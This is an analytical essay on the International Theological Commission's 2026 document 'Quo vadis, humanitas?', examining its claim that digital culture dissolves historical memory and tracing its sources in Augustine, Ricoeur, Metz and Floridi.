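# Digital culture and the loss of historical memory in the Vatican document "Quo vadis, humanitas?"

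## The document and its argument about memory

*Quo vadis, humanitas?* ("Where are you going, humanity?") is a Catholic study of how new technology affects people's understanding of what a human being is. The Vatican released it on 4 March 2026. The International Theological Commission, a body of theologians who advise the Vatican's doctrine office, wrote it in response to artificial intelligence, biotechnology and the hope of engineering a better kind of human. Most of the text is a Christian account of human life and identity, but a shorter part, mainly paragraphs 67 to 75, is about memory. There the Commission argues that digital culture weakens people's sense of history and tends to shut them into a present without past or future.

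### Who wrote it and what authority it has

Pope Paul VI founded the Commission on 11 April 1969 after the Synod of Bishops proposed it, according to the Vatican's profile *International Theological Commission*. *Twentieth Century Theology*, in the Catholic magazine Omnes, traces the idea to the Second Vatican Council (1962–65), where reformers suggested that the doctrine office needed an advisory council of theologians.

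John Paul II gave the Commission its permanent statutes in *Tredecim Anni* (1982). Under them, it helps the magisterium by studying "doctrinal problems of great importance", especially new ones. "Magisterium" means either the official teaching of the pope and bishops, which binds Catholics in varying degrees, or their office as teachers. The pope appoints the members, normally no more than thirty, for five years at a time, and the cardinal who heads the doctrine office presides. According to The Pillar's *‘Quo vadis, humanitas?’* (2026), the Commission currently has 26 members.

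A sub-commission of nine, one fewer than the ordinary minimum in the statutes, worked on the text between 2022 and 2025. The Spanish priest Javier Prades López chaired it, and the other members were Alberto Cozzi, Simon Francis Gaine, Carlos Maria Galli, Reinhard Huetter, Victor Ronald La Barrera Villarreal, Isabell Naumann, Josée Ngalula and Bernard Pottier. The full Commission discussed the topic in its plenary sessions and approved the text unanimously in 2025. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, the Commission's president, then obtained the approval of Pope Leo XIV and authorised publication on 9 February 2026. Piro's *The International Theological Commission (ITC): Humanity’s future lies in relationship, not technology* gives 9 February as the date of the pope's approval, while the Commission's preliminary note gives it as the date of Fernández's authorisation. The Italian and Spanish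 versions came out before the English one.

The members voted *in forma specifica*, which commits the Commission as a body, but not the pope, to the text. Under the 1982 statutes, members may also publish a text that the Commission has approved "only generically", but they publish it as personal work and the Commission takes no responsibility for it. Canon lawyers use the same Latin phrase when a pope adopts another office's act as his own, but here it describes the theologians' vote.

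Leo's approval does not make the document papal teaching either. In the letter that contains the Commission's statutes, John Paul II places the authentic magisterium with the pope and the bishops united to him, and gives theologians the task of helping them. The Commission made the same distinction in 1975, in theses that the Vatican still publishes. It wrote that the magisterium and theologians differ in "the quality of the authority" with which they work, and that the magisterium's authority comes from sacramental ordination. The pope's approval shows at least that he saw no reason to stop publication. A Catholic who doubts that databases wear away memory is disagreeing with a distinguished panel of theologians, but may do so without defying the magisterium.

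An encyclical has a different standing. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical of 15 May on artificial intelligence, Leo XIV (2026) teaches in his own name and addresses all Catholics and "all men and women of goodwill". A footnote lists the Commission's document beside other Church texts on AI, but this citation does not give it the encyclical's rank.

Parts of the argument about memory have papal precedent. When the Commission writes of a loss of the meaning of history, it cites Pope Francis's 2020 encyclical *Fratelli tutti*, in a passage that Tognon, in *The end of historical consciousness?*, reads as a diagnosis of a crisis in historical consciousness. Francis returned to the theme in a letter on Church history, where he wrote of "a present without a past" (Holy See Press Office, 2024). In the paragraph on how computers cause this loss, however, the Commission cites a sociologist and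 a theologian, but no pope.

### Plan and targets

The document has 164 numbered paragraphs (cited as §) and about 28,000 words, by The Pillar's count. In the introduction (§§1–20), the Commission explains that the document marks the sixtieth anniversary of *Gaudium et spes*, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 constitution on the Church in the modern world. The first chapter (§§21–62) is about development. In it, the Commission reviews what popes since the Council have taught about technology, then considers how recent inventions change people's relations with nature, with one another, with themselves and with God. The second chapter (from §63) presents human life as a vocation, a call from God that people answer in a particular time, place and community. The third is about identity. The fourth covers sin, grace and the tensions of human life, such as those between body and spirit or individual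 and community. The conclusion (§§159–164) is about divinisation, the Christian belief that God's grace can raise people to share in divine life, and about the danger that technical progress will sweep the poor aside.

The document's main targets are transhumanism and posthumanism. Transhumanists believe that people can and should use science and technology to overcome their biological limits, including ageing and death. Posthumanists, in the strict sense the Commission gives the word, deny that there is a human form worth preserving and blur the line between human and machine. Mares (2026), in *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God*, rightly says that the theologians criticize these movements most sharply, calling transhumanism a "naive and arrogant" presumption and treating posthumanism as a flight from reality.

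The argument about memory addresses these targets indirectly. The Commission opens the second chapter by conceding that a transhumanist transformation may seem remote from the real condition of humanity. It then turns to ordinary experiences of time, space and belonging, which it believes "a certain idea of technological progress" has compromised or overshadowed. People can lose their sense of history without wanting to live for ever or merge with a machine, so either the argument about memory or the one against transhumanism could succeed even if the other failed.

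### The argument in eight steps

The argument about memory starts in §33, in the first chapter, and continues in §§65–75, in the second. In the second chapter, the Commission begins with historical consciousness, the awareness a person or a people has of coming from a past and moving towards a future. A family passes on something of this awareness when it tells its children why their grandparents emigrated and what they hoped to find. The Commission considers such awareness a fundamental factor in identity, and it traces the idea that history moves towards a promised future to Judaism and Christianity (§65).

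The theologians do not number the steps of their argument, and in §68 they mention correlation before storage. The steps below are in logical order.

1. The digital is an environment (§33). People do more than pick up digital technology for particular tasks. They live inside it, and it gives their activities and relationships a structure of its own.

2. Stored data takes the place of living memory (§68). People once carried the past in memories and in the traditions that those memories formed. Now machines process records, which anyone can call up at any time. But computers, the Commission insists, only store data. They do not remember.

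3. Correlation takes the place of explanation (§68). Online, the organising of information consists in gathering immense amounts of data and calculating probabilities. Once the connections between data are known, the question of why something happened, or what it means, looks out of date.

4. All times become contemporary (§68). When the records of every period lie side by side, equally available, people can lose their consciousness of time. The Commission borrows the word "spatialisation" for this: different times turn into something like places on a map.

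5. Without a past there is no future (§§68 and 70). A present that has lost its past "no longer has a future either", since people need both a solid memory of where they come from and a hope in order to build anything.

6. People feel powerless and withdraw (§69). They depend on vast technical systems over which they have no influence. They lose confidence in their ability to interpret and shape the world, and retreat into small, protected horizons.

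7. Amnesia leaves room for falsified pasts (§70). Where a society has forgotten its history, others can supply an ideological version of it, or deny parts of it, to legitimise power games or justify conflicts.

8. Christian memory and hope are the answer (§§72–75). People have to recover the origin and the goal of history, and the Commission finds the meaning of both in Jesus Christ, in whom God's eternity meets human time. Its model is the Magnificat, Mary's song of praise in the Gospel of Luke, in which Mary remembers what God has done and looks ahead to the generations to come.

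These steps differ in kind, and a reader can accept some without the others. The second and third describe how digital systems work and how people use them, so evidence can support or weaken them. The fifth is a philosophical claim about time. If true, it applies to any people that has lost its past, whether through the internet, a war or a library fire, and much the same goes for the seventh. Only the first four steps tie the loss to digital technology in particular, so the charge against digital culture depends on them.

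In §§70–71 the Commission adds prosperity, excessive faith in science, resignation and a globalised economy to digital culture as causes of forgetting. This makes the argument more believable as a description of the present but weaker as a case against digital culture, because the Commission never says how much of the damage each cause does.

"Quo vadis, humanitas?" also offers little empirical evidence that people are losing their sense of history. The notes to §§67–71 cite Augustine, four modern thinkers and Pope Francis, but no surveys or experiments. The document does cite such research in §46, where it refers to an MIT study of people who wrote essays with an AI assistant when raising the concern that delegating reasoning to machines could dull people's minds.

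### The wording of §68

The argument depends on one sentence in §68, which begins in English, "Digital culture tends to dissolve the 'anamnestic culture' of history". The sentence goes on to say that the culture of memory and hope tends to become "a postmodern culture of a present closed in on itself". "Anamnestic" comes from the Greek for remembering, and an anamnestic culture is one built on remembrance. The term is associated above all with the German theologian Johann Baptist Metz. "Postmodern" is a looser word, commonly used for a culture in which people no longer believe the large stories, religious or political, about where history is heading. The Commission does not define the word, but it observes in §69 that people are now less interested in "universal narratives" than in light, changeable identities, which is close to the usual sense.

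The Italian text of the International Theological Commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026) has the same qualification: "La cultura digitale tende a dissolvere". The Italian is, if anything, slightly clearer, because the repeated preposition ("tende a dissolvere … e a trasformare") shows that "tends" applies both to dissolving one culture and to making another. The claim describes a general drift, so it allows for a teenager who uses an online archive to trace a great-grandfather's regiment, and for communities that remember better because of the internet. It is also hard to test, since the Commission does not indicate how strong the tendency is or which earlier period had the healthier memory.

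The sentence just before it says without such caution that, in the English version, "there is a loss of the sense of history". The Italian, "Si registra oggi una perdita" (roughly "one registers a loss today"), sounds more like a reported finding, though the Commission does not say who has registered the loss. §68 therefore states the loss as fact but qualifies its link to digital culture, so a reader could accept that the loss exists and attribute it to something else, such as schooling.

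Two news reports stated the claim less cautiously than the document does. In *AI could enable 'social control', warns Vatican*, published in the Dubai newspaper Gulf News, Gajitos wrote that, according to the document, "digital technology has weakened humanity's connection to the past" and that everything "was reduced" to a self-contained present. This presents a tendency as an accomplished fact, and translation doesn't explain the change, because the document's Italian and English versions agree on the verb. *Vatican Addresses Humanity in the Age of AI and Transhumanism*, on the news site Statement, kept about half of the qualification, saying that digital technologies "encourage" a culture of the present "in which historical memory fades". Both reports also replaced digital culture with digital technology. This matters because a culture includes what people choose to do with their machines,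 and they could choose otherwise.

Other reporters passed over the argument about memory. Mares covered artificial intelligence, cosmetic surgery and virtual exorcisms in some detail, but not this argument. The National Catholic Register also left it out in *International Theological Commission*, which fairly described the text as a "Vatican-approved document". The Pillar mentioned only a call for renewed attention to the historical side of human experience. Esparza (2026), in *Vatican warns against “tech superhuman” myth*, led with the dream of a superhuman future. The sentence in §33 on digital technology as a living environment got more coverage. Gajitos and Piro quoted it, and Statement paraphrased it.

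## Digital technology as an environment and not only a tool

In §§31–33, the Commission argues that digital technology is an environment that shapes how people think and relate, and not only a tool. Its argument about memory begins with this claim. If so, asking whether people use the technology well or badly leaves something out, because an environment affects people whatever they do in it.

### From motorways to minds

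The International Theological Commission begins by calling new technologies a great resource for humanity "when used well" (§31). Many people conclude that it is enough to tell good applications from harmful ones, because they assume that technology is "nothing more than a tool in our hands". This view is attractive because it places responsibility on persons and fits simple cases, such as a knife that a surgeon or a murderer could use.

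The Commission first argues against the tool view by quoting a message that Leo XIV sent to the AI for Good summit in July 2025. The pope describes humanity as "at a crossroads" and asks for responsibility and discernment in how people develop and use artificial intelligence. This is a weak objection, because someone who regards AI as a tool can agree with nearly all of it, since powerful tools also require care.

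The main argument starts in §32, where the Commission describes the relationship between tool and user as "circular, implying mutual conditioning". People make a tool and decide how to use it, but the tool then changes what they think is possible, and they arrange their lives accordingly. The Commission's example is motorways and high-speed railways, which allow work to spread over a larger area, lead people to travel more, and change both working life and family life.

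The example is well chosen, although the Commission does not explain why. A mother who gets home at eight because her office is ninety kilometres away has not misused the motorway. Her neighbour, who never drives, may lose the village shop because everybody else now drives to a supermarket. Distinguishing good uses of the road from bad ones would help neither of them.

After discussing transport, the Commission turns to "intellectual technologies", by which it means digital technology, social media and artificial intelligence. These affect the individual more than transport does because they bear on "what and how we think". People also use them to express themselves, form identities and keep up relationships, so the resulting change is "more intimate" (§33). The Commission concludes that digital technology is "no longer just a tool" but "a real living environment", with its own way of structuring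 activities and relationships. Piro, whose summary gives this claim its own heading, takes this structuring to be the reason for the word "environment", which seems the natural reading.

The word "just" shows that the Commission does not deny that people use phones as tools. Other Catholic writing also combines the two views. A text from Sacred Heart University (2025) calls AI a tool that people can use for good or harm, and adds that the matter "goes beyond ethics" because the digital revolution affects how human beings understand themselves.

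The Commission also says, less clearly than in its other points, that the idea of what is universal changes, "referring less to the idea of a common nature" than to what people share through global connections. In the older sense, a shepherd whom no one has heard of shares in the universal as much as anyone else, simply by being human, while in the newer sense the universal is what circulates, such as a song or a scandal that reaches every country in a week. The change could matter for memory because the dead can't post anything, but the Commission does not make this connection.

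The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. The motorway example supports the modest claim that a widely used technology changes everybody's options, including those of people who don't use it, though motorways and electric light are also environments in this sense. The Commission makes the more ambitious claim that digital technology reshapes thinking itself, but offers no example of this in §§32–33. Its term "intellectual technologies" also seems to cover maps, clocks and printed books, which changed how people thought too. To say that digital technology is "no longer" just a tool, the Commission needs a reason to believe that it differs from these, which it gives only in its footnotes.

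### The two works in the footnotes

One possible argument for treating digital technology as an environment is in Antón Barba-Kay's *A Web of Our Own Making* (Cambridge University Press, 2023). Barba-Kay holds a chair in the humanities at Deep Springs College, according to The New Atlantis, a journal he has written for. He accepts that tools have always shaped the people who use them, but he thinks digital technology is different in kind. He calls it a "natural technology", one so intuitive that users don't notice how much it is changing their attention. A toddler swiping through photographs has no sense of adapting to a machine, as someone learning to drive does.

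Reviewers have focused on this idea of an unnoticed influence. A review published by The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, argues that devices are powerful because they frame the world without their owners giving them much thought. Merion West's review of *A Web of Our Own Making* rejects the saying that technology is neutral, giving the example of a child with a hammer, to whom everything looks like a nail. That is a fair point about tools in general, but it gives less support to the claim that digital technology is different in kind. If even a hammer alters how its owner sees the world, digital technology may simply do more of the same.

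Barba-Kay's idea is also hard to test. A user who insists that the phone has changed nothing may be right, but one would expect the same answer if its influence were hidden. People's own reports are therefore weak evidence either way, and a sceptic can reasonably ask for other evidence, such as comparisons of how people with and without a given technology think or behave.

The Commission commits itself to rather little of this. It attaches its reference to the sentence about universality, not to the one about a living environment. According to Salvo's *Caught in a Web*, Barba-Kay thinks digital technology is bad and that "nothing can be done about it". If that reading is correct, the Commission could hardly accept the whole book, because its call for discernment assumes that something can be done.

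The other work is much closer to the Commission's wording. In *The Onlife Manifesto*, Luciano Floridi (2015) introduces the conclusions of a group of scholars who believe that information and communication technologies are "not mere tools but rather environmental forces". Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, chaired the group and had coined "onlife" for a condition in which it no longer makes sense to ask whether a person is online or offline. An ordinary example is someone walking to a friend's house while their phone gives directions and shares their location.

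The footnote in "Quo vadis, humanitas?" wrongly dates this work to 2009. The group did its research in 2012 and presented the manifesto in Brussels on 8 February 2013. Floridi's publisher, Springer, lists the hardback as published in December 2014, with a copyright date of 2015. The error may come from the book's copyright page, where 2009 refers to a NASA picture of debris in orbit. The footnote also credits the European Commission's "Directorate-General for Communication", but DG Connect, the department for communications networks, content and technology, organised the group.

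The manifesto seems to have influenced the chapter's structure as well as its vocabulary. The manifesto's preface describes changes in people's relationships "to ourselves, to others and to the world". The Commission cites the book where it introduces its own list of relationships, which includes the same three plus God.

The manifesto says little about memory. The scholars write that an abundance of information "may also result in cognitive overload, distraction, and amnesia (the forgetful present)". The last phrase is very close to the Commission's "present closed in on itself", but the scholars mention this possibility in only half a sentence and do not argue for it there. The theologians do not cite the book again when they discuss memory in §§67–71.

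Floridi and his colleagues also draw a different lesson from the diagnosis. They think the trouble lies largely in old concepts that no longer fit, and they say they do not want "to encourage a philosophy of mistrust". They accept that the line between human, machine and nature has blurred, and they think thought should adapt to this. They call it "illusory" to go on treating artefacts and nature as clearly separate. The Commission can share the manifesto's description of the digital world, but because it disagrees with posthumanism, it cannot treat that description as a reason to revise its idea of a human being.

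### From Benedict XVI to Leo XIV

The idea had appeared in papal messages before the manifesto was published. In *New Technologies, New Relationships*, his annual message for World Communications Day, Benedict XVI (2009) described "fundamental shifts" in communication and human relationships, most evident among the young. In *Truth, Proclamation and Authenticity of Life in the Digital Age*, Benedict XVI (2011) noted that many people compared these changes with the Industrial Revolution. He also observed that taking part in social networks "influences self-awareness", and he warned users against "enclosing oneself in a sort of parallel existence".

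Two years later, Benedict XVI (2013) wrote in *Social Networks* that the digital environment is "not a parallel or purely virtual world" but part of many people's daily experience. This is compatible with his earlier remark, despite the apparent contradiction, because that remark was about how a person may withdraw online, while this one is about what the networks are. In the next sentence, he says that human interaction produces the networks and that they "also reshape the dynamics of communication". *Quo vadis, humanitas?* describes the same mutual conditioning thirteen years later in §32, but the Commission does not cite him for it. Benedict signed the message on 24 January 2013, fifteen days before Floridi's group presented its manifesto in Brussels.

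Benedict spoke of an environment for a practical reason, that Christians ought to be present where people live and need to understand the place first. He saw the dangers, among them a "din of excessive information" that drowns out reason, but he also hoped that a first contact online might lead someone to a community or even a pilgrimage. Pope Francis kept the word but used it more negatively. In a 2019 passage that the Commission quotes in §44, he calls the digital environment one of "loneliness, manipulation, exploitation and violence", though he also calls the web a public square where the young meet easily.

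Leo XIV extends the idea to artificial intelligence in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (§§92, 104, 110 and 135). According to a commentary in Catholic Outlook, he has also remarked that AI does not knock at the door because it is already inside the house. The commentator goes further and calls AI "the air we breathe". The comparison suits something people rarely notice, but it misleads in one respect, because AI, unlike air, has owners.

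Leo mainly adds to this idea by asking who owns and controls the environment. In most countries the state is responsible for the motorways, and citizens can publicly dispute tolls and routes. Private companies own the main digital services, and a company can change what hundreds of millions of people see without asking them. An environment with an owner is in some ways more worrying than one without, because it may be shaped to serve the owner's interests, but it is also more hopeful because someone can be held responsible.

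The Commission knows this but does not build it into its argument about memory. In §36 it complains that the makers of some AI systems have not disclosed their algorithms to any public authority. In §42 it says that media "are not neutral means" and quotes Benedict's encyclical *Caritas in veritate*, which says that people who stress the purely technical nature of the media help to subordinate them to economic interests. Benedict was pointing out that some people benefit from the view that media are only tools. If a platform is only a tool, the blame for whatever happens on it falls on its users. Yet the Commission does not mention the owners in §§31–33, and in §68 it says that "digital culture" tends to dissolve memory, without mentioning any company or government. In §71 it does blame "powerful forces" in the global economy, but for imposing a mass-produced culture, not for how they design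 digital services.

### The charge of determinism

Describing a technology or a culture as acting on people often draws the charge of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and social life follows. In the 1960s the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan described media as environments that people inhabit without noticing. The Welsh critic Raymond Williams replied in *Television* (1974) that accounts like McLuhan's leave out the people and institutions who decide what to build and for what purpose. A reader of Williams could raise the same objection to the Commission, which says in §33 that the digital age "inaugurates a new horizon of meaning" and writes in §69 of "total dependence" on technical systems. If technology alone determined how people live, appeals to responsibility would be pointless.

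The Commission's best defence is in §32, where it writes that users are conditioned only "to some extent", and by the possibilities that tools offer. People can decline a possibility. A fast road makes a long commute easy and tempting, perhaps even expected, but some people still turn down the distant job. The Commission also resists talk of inevitability elsewhere. When it describes a future in which people ask AI to manage the problems that AI has caused, it attributes to "some" the belief that this is "an almost necessary process" (§38). In its summary of John Paul II's teaching, it insists that the goal of development cannot be left to "anonymous laws or mechanisms" (§27).

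This is enough to answer the charge, but the argument has a gap. The Commission describes the conditioning as mutual, yet its example shows only the road's effect on the family. It gives no case of people reshaping a technology, though there are plenty. In 1959, after protests by residents, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors cancelled most of the freeways planned for the city. The residents succeeded because they organised and because an elected body had the power to refuse. They could not have stopped the freeways by driving more thoughtfully.

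Similarly, an online service and a single user influence each other unequally. A user can change a few settings or leave, but leaving may mean losing touch with a school class, a parish or a grandchild. The company that runs the service can change it for everybody, and a legislature can restrict what the company does. *The Onlife Manifesto*, by Floridi's group, argues that such systems spread responsibility among many hands and warns that people may wrongly take this as permission to act irresponsibly. It calls for a fairer division of power and responsibility between public authorities, companies and citizens.

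So the defence against determinism works, but it leaves much of the remaining freedom with institutions rather than individuals. Leo's question about ownership is therefore needed, because a reader of §§31–33 alone learns that people still have choices but not who can make the important ones. The publisher's summary of Barba-Kay's book places the digital revolution "not in Silicon Valley but within each of us". This may be right about attention, but it directs anyone looking for a remedy away from the people with the most power to provide one.

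### What hours online can show

Digital technology takes up a good part of people's days, as it must to count as an environment. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that about 6 billion people, roughly three quarters of humanity, used the internet in 2025. The British regulator Ofcom found that adults in the United Kingdom spent an average of about four and a half hours a day online that year. In a Pew Research Center survey in autumn 2025, four in ten American teenagers said they were online "almost constantly".

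Artificial intelligence has spread faster. In the same survey, 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, and about three in ten did so daily. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) counted some 700 million weekly ChatGPT users by July 2025, equal to about a tenth of the world's adults. Nearly 80% of the conversations involved practical guidance, looking for information or writing. The Commission has this sort of activity in mind when it speaks of technologies that bear on "what and how we think".

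Figures like these are evidence against the idea that most people pick up digital technology for a particular job and then put it away. The teenagers' answer is especially strong evidence, since being online "almost constantly" describes a condition more than an activity. But the figures measure exposure, and the Commission's claim is about influence. The same four and a half hours could include a video call with a grandmother about her childhood, an evening reading a digitised parish register, or two hundred short clips that the viewer soon forgets. The total also doesn't show what the hours replaced. Someone who used to spend the evening watching television may not have given up any storytelling at the dinner table.

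The numbers may also understate how far digital technology acts as an environment. When a bank closes its last branch in a town because most customers use an app, the change affects a pensioner who spends no time online. That pensioner lives in the digital environment even though the survey records zero use. On the other hand, some 2 billion people did not use the internet in 2025, and most of them live in poorer countries. The Commission writes of what digital technology does to "human persons" in general, but for many people the effects so far must be indirect or slight. To find out whether the environment changes people's sense of history, a researcher would have to compare what people remember and how they connect it with their own lives, which counts of hours or users do not measure.

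### Why careful use does not protect memory

In the argument about memory, calling digital technology an "environment" rather than only a tool implies that individuals can't prevent forgetting just by using it better. The Commission is concerned with living memory, the past that people take up together through stories, rites and traditions, and no one can keep that going alone. It is still good advice to put the phone away at dinner, look up the family's history or read something longer than a post, and the culture would change if enough people followed it.

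A grandfather who wants to tell how his village was rebuilt after a war needs someone to listen. Even if he owns no smartphone, or uses one with perfect self-control, he may find that his grandchildren's attention is elsewhere, that the local paper that marked the anniversary each year has closed, and that the village choir now organises itself in a chat group he never sees. This can happen without anyone misusing the technology. Feast days and minutes of silence also depend on other people, because many have to stop at the same time. Individual restraint protects such practices only when others share it, so families, schools, parishes and governments have to act as well as individual users.

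The modest version of the claim, which the motorway example supports, is enough to establish this, so the Commission does not need Barba-Kay's difference in kind. It does not follow that the digital environment is bad for memory, since environments can also help people remember. A war memorial in a town square helps residents remember without any effort on their part, and the digital environment helps emigrants' descendants find one another and then travel together to the village their families left. Any harm must come from what digital systems do with the past, and the Commission's case for it begins with the difference between remembering something and storing it.

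## Living memory and stored data

The second step in the International Theological Commission's argument is that stored data is replacing living memory. This claim rests on a sentence in §68: "But computers do not remember; they merely store data."

In §67, the Commission defines memory as "the recovery of the past in the present" and links it to hope, expecting the two together to move people to act. Suppose a museum's server holds a four-hour recording of a miner describing the explosion that killed his brother. Until someone plays it, nobody remembers anything through it. The past becomes part of what the miner's granddaughter does if she listens and then goes to the anniversary service or asks harder questions about safety at her own workplace.

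By this definition, parish registers and diaries do not remember any more than computers do. The complaint is much older than computers. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells how the god Theuth presented his invention of writing to the Egyptian king Thamus. Thamus objected that people would rely on marks outside themselves and stop exercising their memories, and that writing was an aid to reminding, not to memory. If he was right, the decline began thousands of years before the internet. So even if the distinction between remembering and storing is sound, it does not show that digital technology does anything new.

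### Augustine's psalm and Ricoeur's stories

The Commission's account of time relies on Augustine, the North African bishop who wrote the *Confessions* around the year 400. In Book XI he asks how people can call one time long and another short, as they do every day, when the past no longer exists and the future does not exist yet. He argues that the present exists but has no length, because any stretch of it, even a minute, divides into a part that has gone and a part still to come.

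Augustine answers that the past and the future exist in the mind. He proposes three times, all of them present: a present of past things, which is memory; a present of present things, which is attention; and a present of future things, which is expectation. He tests this on the opening of a hymn by Ambrose, *Deus creator omnium*, which alternates short and long syllables. A listener can tell that the long syllables last twice as long, but can't compare the sounds directly, because the short one has stopped before the long one is complete. Augustine concludes that he is measuring something that stays fixed in his memory, not the sounds themselves.

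Augustine then imagines reciting a psalm he knows by heart. Before he begins, his expectation covers the whole psalm. As he recites, each verse passes from expectation into memory, while his attention stays on the words he is saying. When he finishes, the whole psalm is in his memory. He adds that the same thing happens in each syllable, in any longer action that includes the psalm, in a whole human life and in the history of humankind. He calls this stretching of the mind *distentio*, the "distention of the soul" in §67.

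A phone with a recording of the psalm stores every verse at once. During playback, the software stores its position in the file as a number, so in a sense the phone records how far it has got. But the software doesn't connect the verses already played with those still to come, as a singer does when hearing the second half in light of the first.

Augustine supports §67 less fully than it suggests. In Book X of the *Confessions* he describes memory as a vast palace and a treasury of images. He too believed that memory stores things, since a mind with nothing in store could not recite a psalm. The Commission's sentence therefore depends on the word "merely". Augustine also regards the mind's stretching as something of a misfortune. Soon after the psalm he laments that he is scattered among times whose order he does not understand and, in a phrase from Paul, hopes to forget what lies behind him.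 In the last paragraph of Book XI, to which footnote 69 seems to refer, he denies that God knows the past and future as a singer knows a psalm, because God does not have to pass from expecting to remembering. For Augustine, then, all times are present together only to God. The Commission has this in mind when it accuses people in §68 of presuming to "make all times contemporary" through technology.

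Augustine's example of the psalm also concerns one person's mind, while the Commission is writing about peoples. The same footnote names the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, whose three-volume *Time and Narrative* (1983–85) begins with Augustine's puzzle about time. Ricoeur thought that Augustine had described how the mind stretches across time but not how people join what it spans into a whole. To explain that, he turned to the account of plot in Aristotle's *Poetics*. A plot arranges separate incidents into a whole with a beginning, a middle and an end, so that one thing happens because of another. Ricoeur argued that time becomes human time when people put it into stories.

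He describes three stages. People's lives already lend themselves to stories, since people have aims, meet obstacles and depend on one another. A storyteller then gives the events a plot. Finally, listeners apply the story to their own lives and see their situation differently. For example, a family's papers might show a failed harvest in 1951, a ship's ticket in 1952 and a factory contract in 1953. The grandmother explains that the family left so that the children could go to school, a reason the papers don't record. A granddaughter who hears this may think differently about dropping out of university.

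Ricoeur gives the Commission the account it needs of how many people can share a past and draw a future from it. In the third volume, he lists the devices that connect a person's own sense of time with the time of clocks and stars. These include the calendar, the succession of generations, and the traces that people keep in archives, so he does not oppose stories to records. Stories can also be wrong. A family may believe for a century that it descends from a nobleman until someone checks a passenger list. Without stored records, people cannot find out that their living memory is mistaken, so a Commission worried about falsified history (§70) has good reason to value such records.

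### Metz's anamnestic culture

The phrase "anamnestic culture", which the Commission puts in quotation marks, points to Johann Baptist Metz. Footnote 70 cites his collection *Sul concetto della nuova teologia politica 1967–1997* for "the loss of the sense of history and memory", without a page number. The collection is the Italian edition of *Zum Begriff der neuen Politischen Theologie*, which Metz cites by its German title in *Facing the World* (2014), a translated lecture on his own development. Metz taught in Münster and was a pupil of Karl Rahner, one of the leading Catholic theologians of the twentieth century. He founded what he called a new political theology, which brings faith out of private life and into public history.

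In the obituary essay *Dem Leiden der Menschen ein Gedächtnis geben*, the Viennese theologian Tück (2020) explains that an anamnestic culture understands thinking itself as a form of remembrance. Metz associated this culture with Jerusalem, meaning the Jewish tradition, and contrasted it with Athens, meaning Greek philosophy, in which truth tends to be timeless. He wanted Jewish attention to history and suffering to correct Greek metaphysics. The Passover meal illustrates this idea. The rabbinic rule for the evening is that in every generation people must regard themselves as having come out of Egypt. Guests who knew the date of the exodus and every theory about its route would not fulfil this rule if they felt that it had happened to somebody else.

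Tück warns that the contrast between the two cities may look crude to historians of philosophy, because Greek-speaking Jews were already translating between the traditions in antiquity. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas answered Metz on similar lines. In *Israel oder Athen*, whose subtitle asks to whom anamnestic reason belongs, he recognises intentions he shares with Metz, although he approaches the questions as a methodical atheist. By Tück's account, Habermas has also pointed out that the Bible's legacy passed into modern European philosophy through a long process of translation. If so, the philosophical tradition of Athens preserves more memory than Metz allowed. Remembrance is also not unique to the Bible's heirs. West African griots, for example, have sung the genealogies of families for centuries. This does not undermine the Commission's concern, which extends to all peoples,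 but it counts against treating anamnestic culture as a single inheritance that one technology is now dissolving.

It is unclear whether such a culture existed for digital technology to dissolve. In *Towards an Anamnestic Culture*, Manemann (2002), a member of Metz's school, argues that Christianity still "needs to be an anamnestic culture", one that keeps track of forgotten victims. He says his Church has preserved its memory above all in the liturgy and has not cultivated it publicly. He was writing about how German Catholics dealt with Auschwitz, and his explanation does not involve computers. Metz (2017), in *Memoria passionis*, a book he finished in 2006, also has a section on the "schism" between remembrance in worship and an anamnestic culture. On this view, Catholics had the rite but largely failed to build the culture, whereas §68 reads as if they had built it and were now losing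 it.

### What the document owes to Metz

The document certainly borrows some of its terms from Metz. "Cultural amnesia", which the Commission also puts in quotation marks (§70), is another of his, and a whole part of *Memoria passionis* is titled "Against the spell of cultural amnesia". Since the document cites Metz on this subject, readers can safely attribute both phrases to him, although neither has its own footnote.

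The sentence about computers in §68 also clearly resembles an earlier passage by Metz. Speaking to American Catholic theologians, Metz (1985), in *Theology Today*, said that *Time* magazine had already put the successor of the human being on its cover. This was the robot, a computerised intelligence "which can not remember because it can not forget". He also called it an intelligence without memories, pathos or morals. The resemblance does not prove that the Commission took the sentence from him, because the wording differs, the Commission cites another book, and other writers have had the same thought about computers.

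A similar case is the remark in §70 that human beings are ceasing to be their own memory and becoming their own "unlimited experiment". Metz also wrote that people were becoming their own experiment, and eventually something that technology could reproduce. In one section of *Memoria passionis*, he asks whether the human being has become a "biotechnical anachronism". The idea is therefore his, whatever the source of the sentence. The Commission's footnote instead cites Pope Francis's first encyclical, *Lumen fidei* (2013), quoting a passage in which people count as true only what technology can build and measure. The connection to memory becomes clear later in the same paragraph of the encyclical, which refers to a "massive amnesia in our contemporary world".

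The document also contains smaller echoes of Metz. The Commission writes of a faith in science that promises to heal wounds and free people "from the pain of memory", and Metz feared a culture of amnesia "in which supposedly time heals all wounds". Section 68 refers to a "lack of an end", and Metz had told the Americans that modern people are less afraid that everything will end than "that there will be no end at all".

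The two differ about the cause. In a 1987 lecture reprinted in *Gott in Zeit* (Metz, 2017), Metz blames an idea he calls the myth of unlimited time. He argues that modern people imagine time as an empty, endless line in which nothing can surprise them. As a result, remembering and storytelling lose their authority as ways of knowing and survive as consolation. He quotes the philosopher Gerhard Krüger, for whom the academic study of history has replaced tradition. Metz treats the mass media as a later, contributing cause. He says that television above all pleasantly relieves people of their own memory and turns them into voyeurs of their own history.

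Metz also accuses theologians of removing memory and story from their reasoning long before philosophers did, and keeping them only as decoration. The Commission leaves this accusation out and treats digital culture as the main cause, which Metz could hardly have done in 1987. Much may have changed since then, but if he was right about the order of causes, digital culture continued a loss that was already well advanced, and giving up phones would not restore people's memory.

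### Why memory needs forgetting

Metz's sentence about the robot explains, as §68 does not, that the machine cannot remember because it cannot forget. The argument is that remembering something means bringing it forward from among other things and leaving those behind. A device that holds every item in the same way brings nothing forward, just as underlining every word on a page makes none of them stand out, so it has no memory however much it stores.

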